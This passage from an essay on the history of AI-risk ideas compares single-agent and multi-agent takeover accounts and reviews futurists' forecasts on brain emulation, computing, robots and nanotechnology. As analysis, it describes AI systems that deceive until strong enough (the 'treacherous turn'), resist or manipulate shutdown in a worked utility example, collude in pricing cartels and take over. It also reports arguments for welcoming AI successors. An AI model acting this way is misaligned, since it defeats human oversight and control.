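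The other two papers of 2025 are about groups of AI systems. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Lewis Hammond and colleagues at the Cooperative AI Foundation and elsewhere, draws mainly on game theory and computer science, a different tradition from the futurists'. It sorts failures by the systems' aims and by what people want from them. Systems with the same aim may fail to coordinate, like two self-driving cars that follow different conventions at a junction. Systems with opposing aims may fight. Systems may also cooperate when people need them to compete, as when pricing programs learn to keep prices high. An AI that is good at making credible promises will be better at avoiding wars but also better at forming cartels. Drexler's checks therefore depend on AI systems being bad at making such promises, though peace might require them to be good at it.

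The report also warns that a group might acquire goals or abilities that none of its members has. If a thousand services began to act together like one agent, the single-agent account would apply to them. Drexler had already called for research into this possibility in 2019.

*Distributional AGI Safety*, which Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in December 2025, is the closest of the three to Drexler's services and was probably influenced by them. The paper suggests that general human-level ability may first appear as a "patchwork" in which no single system can do everything, but one agent can divide up a job, hire others with the right skills and tools, and combine the results. A laboratory that tested each agent separately might never notice that the group had crossed a dangerous threshold.

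The paper proposes that developers run such groups in controlled markets, with verified identities, reputations, charges for harm done to others, and circuit breakers that halt trading when something goes wrong. Miller and Drexler used prices to allocate computing power. The paper also uses them to make agents behave, and adds monitoring and outside regulation in case that fails. The proposal depends on useful agents staying inside the market, although their owners will often earn more by connecting them to the rest of the economy.

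### Whether to welcome successors

Some people accept that humans will lose control and don't consider it a tragedy. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson takes up Moravec's phrase and argues that we must free our artificial descendants to adapt to new worlds and choose what they become. He begins by complaining that fear has held back nuclear energy, genetic engineering and other promising technologies, and he doesn't want the same to happen to AI. Moravec had planned to write company law into the minds of his robots, whereas Hanson emphasizes leaving the descendants free.

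Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the training of programs by reward), made a similar case in a 2023 talk, "AI Succession", quoting Moravec with approval. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued for it in four steps: nobody runs the world or speaks for humanity as a whole, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and over time the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power. He compared our position to that of parents, who can try to pass on good values but shouldn't expect to control how their children live.

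The first step of Sutton's argument assumes many actors. He thinks succession is inevitable because no central power exists to prevent it. The lack of such a power is also why Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to agree on a halt. Even if all four of Sutton's steps are right, they show only that succession will happen. Welcoming it also requires believing that the successors will be worth having.

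Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans" (2023) that companies and armies will keep and copy whichever AIs serve them best in competition. He expects this to favour systems that are selfish, deceptive and hard to switch off. Values passed on at the start might not survive many rounds of this selection, a problem Moravec's Exes also faced.

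The argument has since reached a general audience. Spinney's (2026) *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?*, first published in The Guardian on 31 May 2026, opens with a Silicon Valley dinner party where all the guests worked in AI. According to one guest's paraphrase, the host marvelled that theirs was the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically, because they could upload their minds instead. The guests themselves would carry on, as in Moravec's operation, whereas Hanson and Sutton are asking people to make way for somebody else.

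## How the four technical forecasts have fared

The guests at that dinner were counting on mind uploading, which Hanson expected to arrive before human-level AI. As of December 2026, nobody has faithfully emulated even a worm with about 300 neurons, while designed AI writes software, proves theorems and can pass for a person in short conversations. Hanson was almost certainly wrong about the order. He could still be right about the timing, because in 2008 he predicted that emulation would take two to six decades, and fewer than two have passed.

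### Copying a brain

In *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), Sandberg and Bostrom drew up a detailed plan after an Oxford workshop that Hanson took part in. Engineers would slice a preserved brain, photograph every slice, trace the neurons by computer and turn the result into software. Nobody knew how much detail the software would need, so Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed for each of several levels of detail and the earliest year in which $1 million would buy it.

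| What the software models | Calculations per second | Earliest year, supercomputer trend | Earliest year, ordinary-computer trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons as simple units that fire | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrical activity in each part of a neuron | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 |
| Proteins | 10^26 | 2048 | 2093 |
| Single molecules | 10^43 | 2111 | 2201 |

"Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap" (2008) concluded that if modelling the brain's electrical activity is enough, human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century, and emulation of simple mammals ten to twenty years earlier. Computing hardware has already fallen behind the faster of the projected trends. Frontier, the first American supercomputer to reach 10^18 calculations per second, did so in 2022 and cost about $600 million.

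Sandberg and Bostrom expected computing power and money for scanning to be the main obstacles. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, found that the more basic shortage is data on what neurons do. A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect but leaves out much of what determines how they respond, so researchers also have to record living neurons. The best recordings capture about 80 per cent of a larval zebrafish's brain at once, and half of a worm's neurons. According to Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, a chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, so computing power can't be what is preventing emulation of the worm, which has fewer.

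Mapping has gone much better. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) describes a map of 166,700 neurons, published in September, covering the brain, the nerve cord and the neck between them. The map took 44 person-years of work. At the same rate per neuron, a human brain would take about 23 million, but the rate is improving fast. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that a mouse brain would need up to 17 years of work and at least $7 billion for checking the traced neurons alone. Schons now thinks the whole job could take about five years and cost $100 million.

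In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean itself, and then eats. Carboncopies, a nonprofit that works on brain emulation, reports that Eon's chief executive seemed to confirm online that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gives a more modest account of how it works:

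1. When the virtual fly touches sugar, the program activates the taste neurons in a simplified model of about 140,000 brain neurons.
2. The activity spreads through the model for 15 milliseconds of simulated time.
3. The program reads a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from a fly's brain to its body.
4. Separate software, which the developers trained to imitate real flies, turns those commands into leg movements. The movements change what the fly senses, and the cycle starts again.

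The team set by hand how strongly each command affects the body. What the fly sees has little effect on what it does, and learning, hunger and hormones are largely missing. Much of the walking skill is in the trained software, so a lifelike walk is weak evidence that the brain model is right. Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington showed this by connecting a model of a worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body and training the combination to walk. Eon's Philip Shiu agrees in The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* that his company's fly isn't a full copy. Mineault (2026) found similar problems in the amateur demonstrations that followed the September map, in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* The fly that seemed to play a video game had trained on a single track and made little use of its eyes.

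The lack of learning is the most serious gap for Hanson's economy. A copied lawyer who can't form new memories couldn't work through a contract. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* suggests that an emulation without learning might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes. It also estimates that running one emulation at human speed would take 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, the memo's central figure of 20,000 chips comes to $40,000 for an hour of thought, far above any lawyer's wage. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons at 1/120 of natural speed, but they had to guess the wiring from a brain scan far too coarse to show single cells. Schons expects a human emulation within the next few decades, as does the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*.

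Hanson's wage argument holds even without emulation, because his growth equation requires only machines that can do a worker's job. If an AI system does a bookkeeper's work for $1 of computing an hour, competition pushes the bookkeeper's pay towards $1, just as competition from a copied bookkeeper would. The timing may differ, though, because an upload would start with all of one person's abilities, while AI acquires abilities unevenly. Hanson's model of gradual automation therefore fits AI better, and in that model wages can rise for a long time before they fall.

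Most of the social detail in *The Age of Em* depends on emulation. AI workers have no spouses or childhood friends, and lenders don't have to search for people willing to live on subsistence pay. More importantly, Hanson expected emulations to respect human savings partly because they would be people who lived under the same institutions and hoped to retire too. Nobody can assume that about AI workers, so his argument that wages will fall applies to AI much better than his argument that human investors will be safe.

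### Computing power and robots

Moravec's hardware forecast has held up best. In 1998 he expected cheap machines to reach his estimate for the brain, 10^14 instructions per second, in the 2020s. In January 2025 Nvidia began selling a $2,000 graphics card, the RTX 5090, that performs about 10^14 calculations per second. An instruction and one of these calculations aren't quite the same, and the card reaches that speed only on work it can split into parallel pieces. The forecast was still very good for one made 27 years earlier.

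Kurzweil's forecast was much higher. He predicted that $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations per second by about 2020, or by 2025 without special chips and borrowed computers. By the same measure, $1,000 bought about 5 × 10^13 in 2025, roughly a 200th of what he predicted. The shortfall is about sixfold if we count the very low-precision arithmetic that many AI programs can use.

Moravec's robots are well behind his schedule. For 2010, he predicted person-sized machines with 5,000-MIPS computers that could dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. He also predicted a small vacuum cleaner that would learn its way around a home and return to a dock to recharge. The vacuum cleaner arrived, although the first Roomba, in 2002, couldn't map a room. The larger robot is only now appearing. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 household robot, and planned for remote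 human operators to guide it through chores it hadn't learned. Ordinary computers passed 5,000 MIPS long before 2025, so speed can't have been the only obstacle.

Driving shows how long it can take to automate the last part of a physical task. In 1995 a Carnegie Mellon vehicle using a 25-MIPS laptop steered itself for more than 95 per cent of a trip across the United States. Waymo started the first fully driverless taxi service open to the general public in 2020, in part of the Phoenix area. Robots have spread faster where their owners control the surroundings. Moravec counted about 10,000 commercial mobile robots in the world in 1999, and by mid-2025 Amazon alone had a million robots in its warehouses.

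Moravec was right that seeing and handling things would be harder for machines than reasoning. But he expected reasoning to come last, in the 2030s, because he thought engineers would build it on top of a robot's experience of the physical world. AI companies instead trained programs on enormous amounts of human writing. A language model can adapt a Stroganoff recipe for a guest who can't eat mushrooms, but researchers are still trying to build a robot that can reliably cook it in an unfamiliar kitchen.

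This reversal removes a protection that Moravec's account implicitly depended on. On his schedule, people would have had three decades to practise writing motives into machines too simple to find loopholes, but machines that can look for loopholes came first.

Moravec expected robots to replace farm and factory workers first while people moved into services, but a program without a body competes first with translators, programmers and clerks. The problem of demand he described remains, because displaced office workers lose the wages they would spend, just as displaced farm workers would. His remedy of taxing companies to pay everybody a pension also still applies.

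Moravec's forecast of many competing companies now looks less likely. He imagined robot makers working with hardware that anyone could buy, and a $2,000 card matches his figure for the computing power needed to run a mind. But training a model takes far more computation. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 calculations to train GPT-4. At Moravec's rate, one brain would need more than 6,000 years to do that many. Few companies can pay for that much computation, although many more can run or adapt a model once somebody releases it.

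### Kurzweil's 2029

Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, a date many people thought far too early. In 2002 Mitch Kapor, one of the Foresight Institute's early backers, bet him that it wouldn't happen. Under their rules, three judges each interview every candidate for two hours. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran a version with five-minute text conversations. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to play a particular kind of person, judges took it for the human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they picked the real people. A five-minute test is much easier than a two-hour one, but Kurzweil's prediction no longer looks far-fetched.

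Human-level AI is a harder target than the Turing test, and expert forecasts for it have moved towards Kurzweil's date, which once seemed extreme and is now fairly ordinary. In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, 2,778 AI researchers gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had given 2060. Several heads of AI companies now expect human-level AI by about 2029 or sooner, though they have a commercial interest in saying so. The 2026 emulation memo forecasts it within 20 years and probably within five to ten.

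Kurzweil may be right about the date for partly the wrong reasons. He expected programmers to scan the brain, work out how each region works, and copy it. But the development of today's language models drew little on brain scans, and neuroscientists still can't explain a worm's behaviour neuron by neuron. He was right that cheaper computing would be decisive. Still, the agreement in dates supports the rest of his timetable much less than it seems to, because the later steps depend on brain science and tiny machines, which haven't kept pace.

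The merger of people and machines is the clearest example. In 2005 Kurzweil expected software to run inside people's brains during the 2020s. In January 2024 Neuralink put an implant with 1,024 electrodes into the brain of a paralysed man, who learned to move a cursor and play chess with it. The implant has changed his life, but it is more like a new kind of mouse than an extra layer of thought, and nobody has nanorobots travelling through their brain.

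According to Schons, the largest recordings follow about a million neurons in a mouse, 20 times a second. A whole human brain would require about 17 trillion readings per second, nearly a million times as many. Recording rates rose about a thousandfold in the past forty years, so closing the gap at that pace would take roughly eighty more. Useful implants may need to record far fewer neurons, but electrodes damage the tissue they pass through, and the optical method works only near the brain's surface and usually requires genetically altered cells. Nobody knows how to build the nanorobots that Kurzweil wanted to use instead.

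If AI surpasses people in the next decade or two, it will almost certainly do so before many people can join their minds to it. Kurzweil's assurance that we will be the superior minds would then be wrong for the period when it matters most. His weaker claim, that machines will learn from human culture, has come true more literally than he expected, since companies train their models on human writing. But human writing contains lies and plans for conquest as well as kindness, so a model trained on it won't necessarily share our better aims.

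### Could anyone build an assembler?

Kurzweil's nanorobots depend on the kind of manufacturing that Drexler proposed. In *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, Kurzweil (2003) predicted that such manufacturing would help overcome poverty and disease by the 2020s. He was responding to the best-known criticism of Drexler's chemistry, by Richard Smalley of Rice University, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon.

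Smalley first argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that, to control a reaction, an assembler would need a separate "finger" for each atom involved. Because the fingers would also be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to release what they held. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces the four letters in which the two men then debated the question.

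Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His assembler would bring whole molecules together, and their atoms would stay in place because they were already bonded to their neighbours. Enzymes and ribosomes also do precise chemistry without fingers. Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could work, which the Foresight Institute treated as an important concession. He then asked where the assembler would get its enzymes and what liquid they would work in. He said enzymes need water, and that chemistry in water can make wood and bone but not steel or a silicon crystal.

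Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and mechanical arms would position each molecule and keep it away from anything it shouldn't react with. He claimed that they could perform millions of operations a second as reliably as a computer switches bits. Smalley objected that pushing two molecules together usually causes some reaction, but seldom the intended one, just as pushing a boy and a girl together doesn't make them fall in love. The atoms must follow a particular path as they rearrange, he said, and an arm controls only a few of the directions they can move in. He expected very few reactions to work reliably.

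Smalley was wrong to say that enzymes work only in water, because chemists had known since the 1980s that some also work in organic solvents. His objection about the list of reactions was stronger, and only experiments could settle it. Drexler had calculations to support a few reactions, but a general-purpose factory would need many reliable ones.

Very little money went into testing whether molecular manufacturing was possible. Smalley feared that talk of runaway machines would turn the public against nanotechnology, while Drexler thought that failing to develop molecular manufacturing would amount to unilateral disarmament. Two days after their exchange appeared, President George W. Bush signed a law that authorised $3.7 billion for nanotechnology over four years. According to The New Atlantis (2004), lawmakers discussing the field's industrial promise had Drexler's vision in mind rather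 than products such as stain-free trousers. The programme nevertheless concentrated on materials, electronics and medicine. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what Drexler's kind of manufacturing could achieve, and recommended experiments.

By 2004, Drexler had moved further from the replicators he described in 1986. In a paper that year, he and Chris Phoenix argued that a factory could make another factory without any machine that moves about, feeds on natural materials or evolves. They wanted developers to avoid self-contained replicators, which they considered unnecessary and harder to build.

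Researchers can now place individual phosphorus atoms in silicon with the tip of a microscope, and fold DNA into shapes about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre across. The first method is precise but very slow. At one atom a minute, a microscope would take about 1,900 years to assemble the billion atoms of Drexler's replicator, which was supposed to copy itself in 17 minutes. DNA shapes form in enormous numbers at once, but they are soft and can't build copies of themselves from simple chemicals. Drexler suggested in his reply to Smalley that molecules which assemble themselves could be the first stage on the way to a factory, and the field is still at about that stage forty years after *Engines of Creation*.

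This counts against Drexler's belief in 1986 that competition would force countries to develop assemblers quickly. It doesn't prove Smalley right, because hardly anyone has seriously tried to build one. The idea that a one-day lag would be fatal depends on machines that double in minutes, so it has no basis until somebody can build them. An AI company can copy its software in minutes, but it has to wait months for more chips and years for new chip factories. Takeover stories in which an AI gets nanotechnology within a week are somewhat less convincing for the same reason, though an AI might find another way to get power.

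Drexler's fear that governments might stop needing their people still applies, since AI and ordinary robots could do the work of clerks, engineers and soldiers without molecular assemblers. He also expected AI to master engineering before conversation, but companies built systems that were good at conversation before they could be trusted with much engineering. Anyone who wants to confine a powerful AI therefore has to assume that it can also argue with the people guarding it.

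## Why the single-agent account gained more hold

All four futurists got important parts of the technology wrong, which may help explain why people who work on AI safety preferred the single-agent account, though never as completely as its reputation suggests. In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo called this account the main thesis of Yudkowsky and Bostrom when they founded the field, and traced most later arguments to it. By then, though, Hanson and Christiano were disputing its prediction of a sudden jump in ability. Drexler and the researcher Rohin Shah doubted that an advanced AI would act to maximise a single measure of value.

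### What people in the field believe

The most useful survey dates from August 2020. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, wrote to 135 prominent researchers in AI safety and governance, including people at MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute and Open Philanthropy, and 75 replied. The researchers had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. They then estimated the probability that it had happened in each of these ways:

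1. One AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
2. Many AIs that have accidentally learned to seek influence fail catastrophically, and people lose all control of the future.
3. AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some of their influence.
4. AI makes a war between humans much worse.
5. Somebody deliberately misuses AI.
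6. Something else happens.

The median answer for each of the first five scenarios was between 10 and 12.5 per cent. The averages were between 15 and 18 per cent, so the two scenarios with many AIs, both from Christiano, together got about twice as much as the single-agent one. Respondents disagreed widely. A quarter of them gave the single-agent scenario 5 per cent or less, a quarter gave it 20 per cent or more, and at least one gave it 70 per cent or more. They also had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

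Sixty-nine per cent said they had lowered their estimate for the single-agent scenario since their first year in the field, though some may have done so because they came to expect another disaster first. Clarke and colleagues add that this scenario had received far more scrutiny than the others, nearly all of which had become prominent only in the previous four years or so. In 2020 the single-agent account therefore still received most of the field's attention, although researchers gave it only a modest share of their credence.

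Later evidence is patchier. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. The most common disaster scenario was takeover by a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from what people want. Seven experts accepted it to some degree and two explicitly rejected it. Only two discussed whether one AI or many would end up in control, and both thought one was more likely. Nobody from MIRI was available, so the interviews probably understate support for the single-agent account.

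The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that researchers had paid most attention to AI systems that undermine human control without being told to. This covers a revolt by thousands of systems as well as by one. In February 2026, 59 leading figures answered a survey before a meeting on existential risks. Forty-three wanted more effort on the danger of people using AI to seize power, while the group on average leaned very slightly towards less effort on misaligned AI. Critics objected that the organisers had invited many like-minded people and recommended essays that argued for this change. The question was also about where extra effort should go, so someone could think misaligned AI the most likely danger and still believe that enough people were working on it.

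Outside the field, the account has much less support. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3 per cent of the AI researchers it surveyed said out-of-control AI worried them most. One step of the account, AI that improves AI, has more support inside the leading companies. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), based on 25 interviews, found that researchers there regularly discuss this step and that their superiors encourage this, while academics remain sceptical.

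The single-agent account was the leading view among AI safety researchers from about 2000 until the mid-2010s, and it kept most of their attention for some years after that. There is no sign that it was ever the leading view among AI researchers in general. Its rise took place in a small group, mostly before language models existed.

### The quality of the arguments

If the single-agent account spread because its arguments were better, its lead should have survived once more people examined them, but it did so only partly. Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, points out that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* relied on a sudden jump in ability at three places. The jump gives one AI a decisive lead, rules out learning from mistakes, and allows a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to stop pretending. Without a jump, people would probably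 first see weaker systems try to deceive them and fail.

Christiano and Katja Grace later dropped the idea of a jump in capability but kept the worry about AIs' goals. According to a summary posted with Adamczewski's essay, this is possible because one AI must be far ahead of the second-best AI to defeat the others, but AIs in general only have to be far ahead of people to push them aside. That can happen even if the AIs are evenly matched.

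The argument about goals therefore lasted better than the argument for a single winner. It also addressed a danger that the rivals had mostly overlooked. Kurzweil offered little protection against a hostile AI beyond the market, and Moravec's built-in company law did not cover the Exes. Their cases fit the explanation fairly well. Drexler's in 1986 does too, because he could not say why the first assembler should arrive suddenly.

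Hanson used more historical data than his opponents, and the audience at the Jane Street debate moved slightly towards him, yet few safety researchers adopted his picture of an economy of copied minds. Not many people had compared the accounts closely, either. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Garfinkel thought in 2020 that the classic arguments had received too little scrutiny given how much effort people were investing in them. Apart from Bostrom's book and Yudkowsky's essays, he found very little writing on how an AI accident could end in existential catastrophe.

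### Something to work on

In 2008, Yudkowsky's account gave graduate students who believed it a research problem, while Hanson's gave them a reason to buy shares. Students who believed Yudkowsky could try to work out how to give a machine goals that stay safe as it becomes more capable, and perhaps publish the result.

*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) describes how work on AI risk moved in the 2000s from futurism to decision theory, the mathematics of rational choice. AI research was similarly moving towards modelling systems as agents that maximise expected value. Soares and others later used this approach to study the seemingly simple problem of building a machine that lets people switch it off.

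Suppose a machine gets 10 points for finishing its task. If shutdown is worth 0 points, the machine will resist it. If shutdown is worth 12, the machine will try to bring it about, perhaps by frightening its owners. Even at exactly 10, the machine has a reason to gamble. It can choose a plan that earns 20 points half the time and nothing otherwise, then provoke a shutdown for 10 points whenever the plan fails. This averages 15 points, so the machine prefers it to doing the job properly for 10.

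The single-agent puzzle involves only one machine and its owners, so a person can work on it with pencil and paper. Adding a thousand competing machines, a labour market and a tax system would make it more realistic but much harder to solve. This convenience is not evidence about whether the future will contain one powerful machine or many.

If researchers follow problems they can work on, accounts without such problems should lose influence, then regain it when somebody supplies some. Kurzweil's and Hanson's accounts fit the first half of this prediction. Kurzweil left most of the work to the market, and Hanson gave economists a growth model but gave computer scientists very little to build. Moravec had a suitable problem, since writing the law into a robot company's motives is close to what researchers now call alignment. But he expected robot makers to solve it decades later, on machines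 that didn't exist yet.

Drexler is harder to fit to this explanation, because he and Miller gave programmers detailed designs for software markets in 1988, when computer scientists could have tried them. But those designs were mainly about using computers efficiently, and his plans for preventing disaster needed molecular assemblers, which did not exist. The later recovery of the multi-agent account supports the explanation. Hammond and colleagues' 2025 report on groups of AI systems included questions from game theory and computer science that researchers could start on at once.

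Research methods may also have kept attention on single systems after many researchers had stopped expecting a single winner. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a neural network, was the most popular research direction in *Big Picture AI Safety*, with six people in favour and two against. Four people favoured tests of a model's outward behaviour. Researchers usually apply both methods to one model at a time. A thousand safe-looking models could still form a dangerous group, as Tomašev and colleagues warned in 2025, but a small team can finish testing one model.

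### Bad news and good news

Moravec thought our successors should inherit the Earth, and Kurzweil expected us to become those successors. Neither gave readers much reason to spend a career preventing superintelligence from going wrong. The single-agent account treats the outcome as a catastrophe, so it should appeal more to people who want to prevent catastrophes.

This is partly circular, because AI safety is by definition a field for people who think AI might do great harm, and those who welcomed the new minds mostly went elsewhere. In 2005 Kurzweil reached a far larger public than Yudkowsky did, but his confidence may have put off academic readers. Burden and colleagues recall that the astronomer Martin Rees placed Kurzweil and Vinge on or beyond the edge of "the visionary fringe", and compared belief in the singularity to some Christians' belief that they will be taken up to heaven in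 the Rapture.

Hanson partly fits this pattern too. He warned that wages would collapse, but he also thought that billions of busy copied minds might lead worthwhile lives, so a reader could accept his forecast and feel no urgency. Drexler does not fit. *Engines of Creation* warned of dead biospheres and of governments that discard their people, and it asked readers to act before either happened. Ten years later, Yudkowsky was still hoping to speed up the arrival of superintelligence. Drexler's warning came well before his, so alarm alone does not explain why the single-agent account gained more hold.

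His alarm may have faded because he tied it mainly to assemblers. When the American nanotechnology programme turned to materials and medicine after 2003, the danger he had described seemed to recede, although his worries about AI and governments did not depend on assemblers.

### Betting on the wrong technology

Drexler's case might suggest that each rival account lost influence along with the technology it relied on. Hanson's relied on brain emulation, Kurzweil's on brain scans and nanorobots, and Moravec's on robots that would learn to handle the physical world before they learned to reason.

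The dates don't support this as a general explanation. Bostrom had assembled most of the single-agent account by 2003. In 2008, he and Sandberg could still publish a serious plan for emulating a human brain by the middle of the century, so nobody then had strong grounds for rejecting Hanson's picture because brain emulation had failed. The explanation also doesn't fit Kurzweil and Moravec, who were right that cheap computing would matter enormously, because this did little to win acceptance for their pictures of society.

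The single-agent writers hadn't foreseen language models either. Yudkowsky expected programmers to design a seed AI, and Bostrom once expected them to copy the brain's methods. Language models later cast doubt on part of the account. Alex Turner, one of the researchers in *Big Picture AI Safety*, said that AI systems had not turned out to be "literal genies" that misread every request. A user can ask for a small program in a few words and usually get what they wanted. Turner still considered an AI takeover possible, but only because someone might order one.

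The single-agent account gained hold partly because it was not tied to a particular technology. Bostrom defined superintelligence by what it can do and left open how anyone would build it. A seed AI, an upload or a descendant of ChatGPT could all fit his definition. In the same set of interviews, Daniel Filan recalled that many people had once expected the first general intelligence to resemble AlphaGo, and suspected that they were now making the same mistake with language models. Each time expectations changed, supporters of the single-agent account could change the kind of machine they had in mind and keep the rest of the account.

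Hanson's growth equation is just as flexible, but he put his greatest effort into the social detail of *The Age of Em*. A reader who doubted brain emulation could put the whole book aside and miss an economic argument that doesn't depend on emulation.

Because the single-agent account can fit any change in technology, it is hard to refute by watching technology develop, and its survival is weak evidence that it is true.

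### Institutes, forums and money

Yudkowsky had an institute from 2000, and Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Both could pay people to think about dangerous AI. If organisations determine which ideas spread, this might be enough to explain why the single-agent account gained more hold.

Drexler already had the Foresight Institute, however. It was mainly dedicated to nanotechnology, and its experience suggests that an organisation helps only the subject it is dedicated to. The institutes associated with the single-agent account also didn't exclude people who held rival views. Drexler worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, and Hanson was a research associate there. Hanson had also provided the blog on which Yudkowsky argued against him.

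Some of the money reached Hanson too. In June 2016, Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, awarded his university a three-year grant, which came to $277,435 after a small addition in 2017. Open Philanthropy's *George Mason University — Research into Future Artificial Intelligence Scenarios* explains that Hanson would study a future in which people build AI by steadily accumulating software tools, with no single firm, group or state in control. The funder didn't necessarily think this was the most likely future, but wanted careful analysis of many possibilities. Its main worry was that advanced AI might be very different from other software.

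The grant shows that at least one large funder would pay for a rival account. But Open Philanthropy believed that Hanson wouldn't do the work soon without the grant, and was fairly confident that nobody else planned to fund it. Many-actor research therefore depended on a funder that considered other futures at least as likely. The worry about software also proved reasonable, because companies trained language models as large general systems rather than assembling them from a growing collection of small tools.

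Money probably did more to spread the single-agent account than to make it popular. Burden and colleagues describe Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the success of deep learning as a rallying cry that attracted researchers and funds after 2014. The account had already led the field for a decade by then. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) study how the community then sustained itself through online forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They begin with an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, argues on the forums, and takes a job building language models. Such a student would meet the single-agent account first and might not hear about Moravec's tax on robot companies until much later, if at all.

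Their description convincingly explains how newcomers learn what counts as a serious question, but is less convincing about what they end up believing. Sixty-nine per cent of respondents to the 2020 survey had moved away from the single-agent scenario after joining. Garfinkel and Adamczewski wrote their criticisms at the Future of Humanity Institute itself, and Drexler commented on Adamczewski's draft.

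The field's isolation may have mattered more than any pressure to agree. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers who built their own intellectual world escaped academia's burdens but perhaps lost some of its strengths. Economists could have tested Hanson's claims about wages and growth, but few read the forums. Even insiders missed things, and one reader of Adamczewski's essay felt discouraged from commenting because others might already have discussed every point in a private document.

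### The TESCREAL critique

Some critics look further back for the cause. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces a 2024 paper in which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres ask why so many companies want to build human-level AI. Their acronym TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism (a movement that tries to find how to do the most good) and longtermism (the view that we should give great weight to the distant future). They argue that these movements have members in common, as well as values that descend from Anglo-American eugenics. Jaiswal (2025), in a summary with the same title, explains their more practical argument that a general system with undefined uses can't be made safe in the way an ordinary product can.

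Hanson, Moravec, Drexler, Kurzweil, Bostrom and Yudkowsky all took part in the Extropian circle, so their shared background can't explain why one of their accounts did better than the rest. It might even lead us to expect a different account to succeed, since most Extropians distrusted central power, and Hanson's markets suited them better than Yudkowsky's Sysop.

In 2023, James Hughes, who had argued with Hanson about copied workers, and Eli Sennesh replied to an earlier version of the critique. They thought the critique resembled a conspiracy theory and ignored the left-wing side of futurism, to which Hughes belonged. The connection with eugenics would matter more if critics could show that it had shaped a particular step of the argument. One candidate is the idea that intelligence is a single quantity that gives power to whoever has the most. This idea makes a lone superintelligence easy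 to imagine. Miller and Drexler had already questioned it when they called human society the most intelligent system known.

Gebru and Torres also recommend building systems for defined tasks, which is close to what Drexler, whose ideas came out of the same circle, proposed in 2019.

The science writer Adam Becker offers a different explanation in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He thinks futures like these appeal to rich technologists because they turn every problem into a technical one, justify endless growth and promise an escape from human limits. This describes Kurzweil's appeal well, but it is harder to apply to Yudkowsky and Soares, who want governments to halt the companies that make those technologists rich. Becker's supporters can answer that a warning about world-ending power also advertises the product. That may help explain why companies tolerate the single-agent account, but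 it is a weaker explanation of why safety researchers found the account persuasive in 2003, when there was no product to advertise.

### Making use of the rivals

The remaining explanation is that Yudkowsky and Bostrom incorporated the others' ideas into their own account. Drexler's nanotechnology became a weapon that an escaped AI could use, and Hanson's emulation became one of several routes to superintelligence. Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power helped them estimate when superintelligence might arrive. If this borrowing helped the single-agent account spread, the rivals' ideas should have survived mainly where that account used them, and the rest should have dropped out of discussion.

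*Superintelligence* covers replicators and the wages of copied workers in some detail, but barely covers Moravec's pensions or Kurzweil's merger. A reader with limited time could reasonably feel that this one book had covered the whole subject.

Hanson's case shows why the borrowing went mostly one way. He described an era that might last two years and made no forecast for the next one. Bostrom described a final outcome that could follow almost any era, so he could place Hanson's economy before it without denying anything Hanson had written. Hanson could not add a superintelligence that rules everything to his own account, because its victory would end the economy he described.

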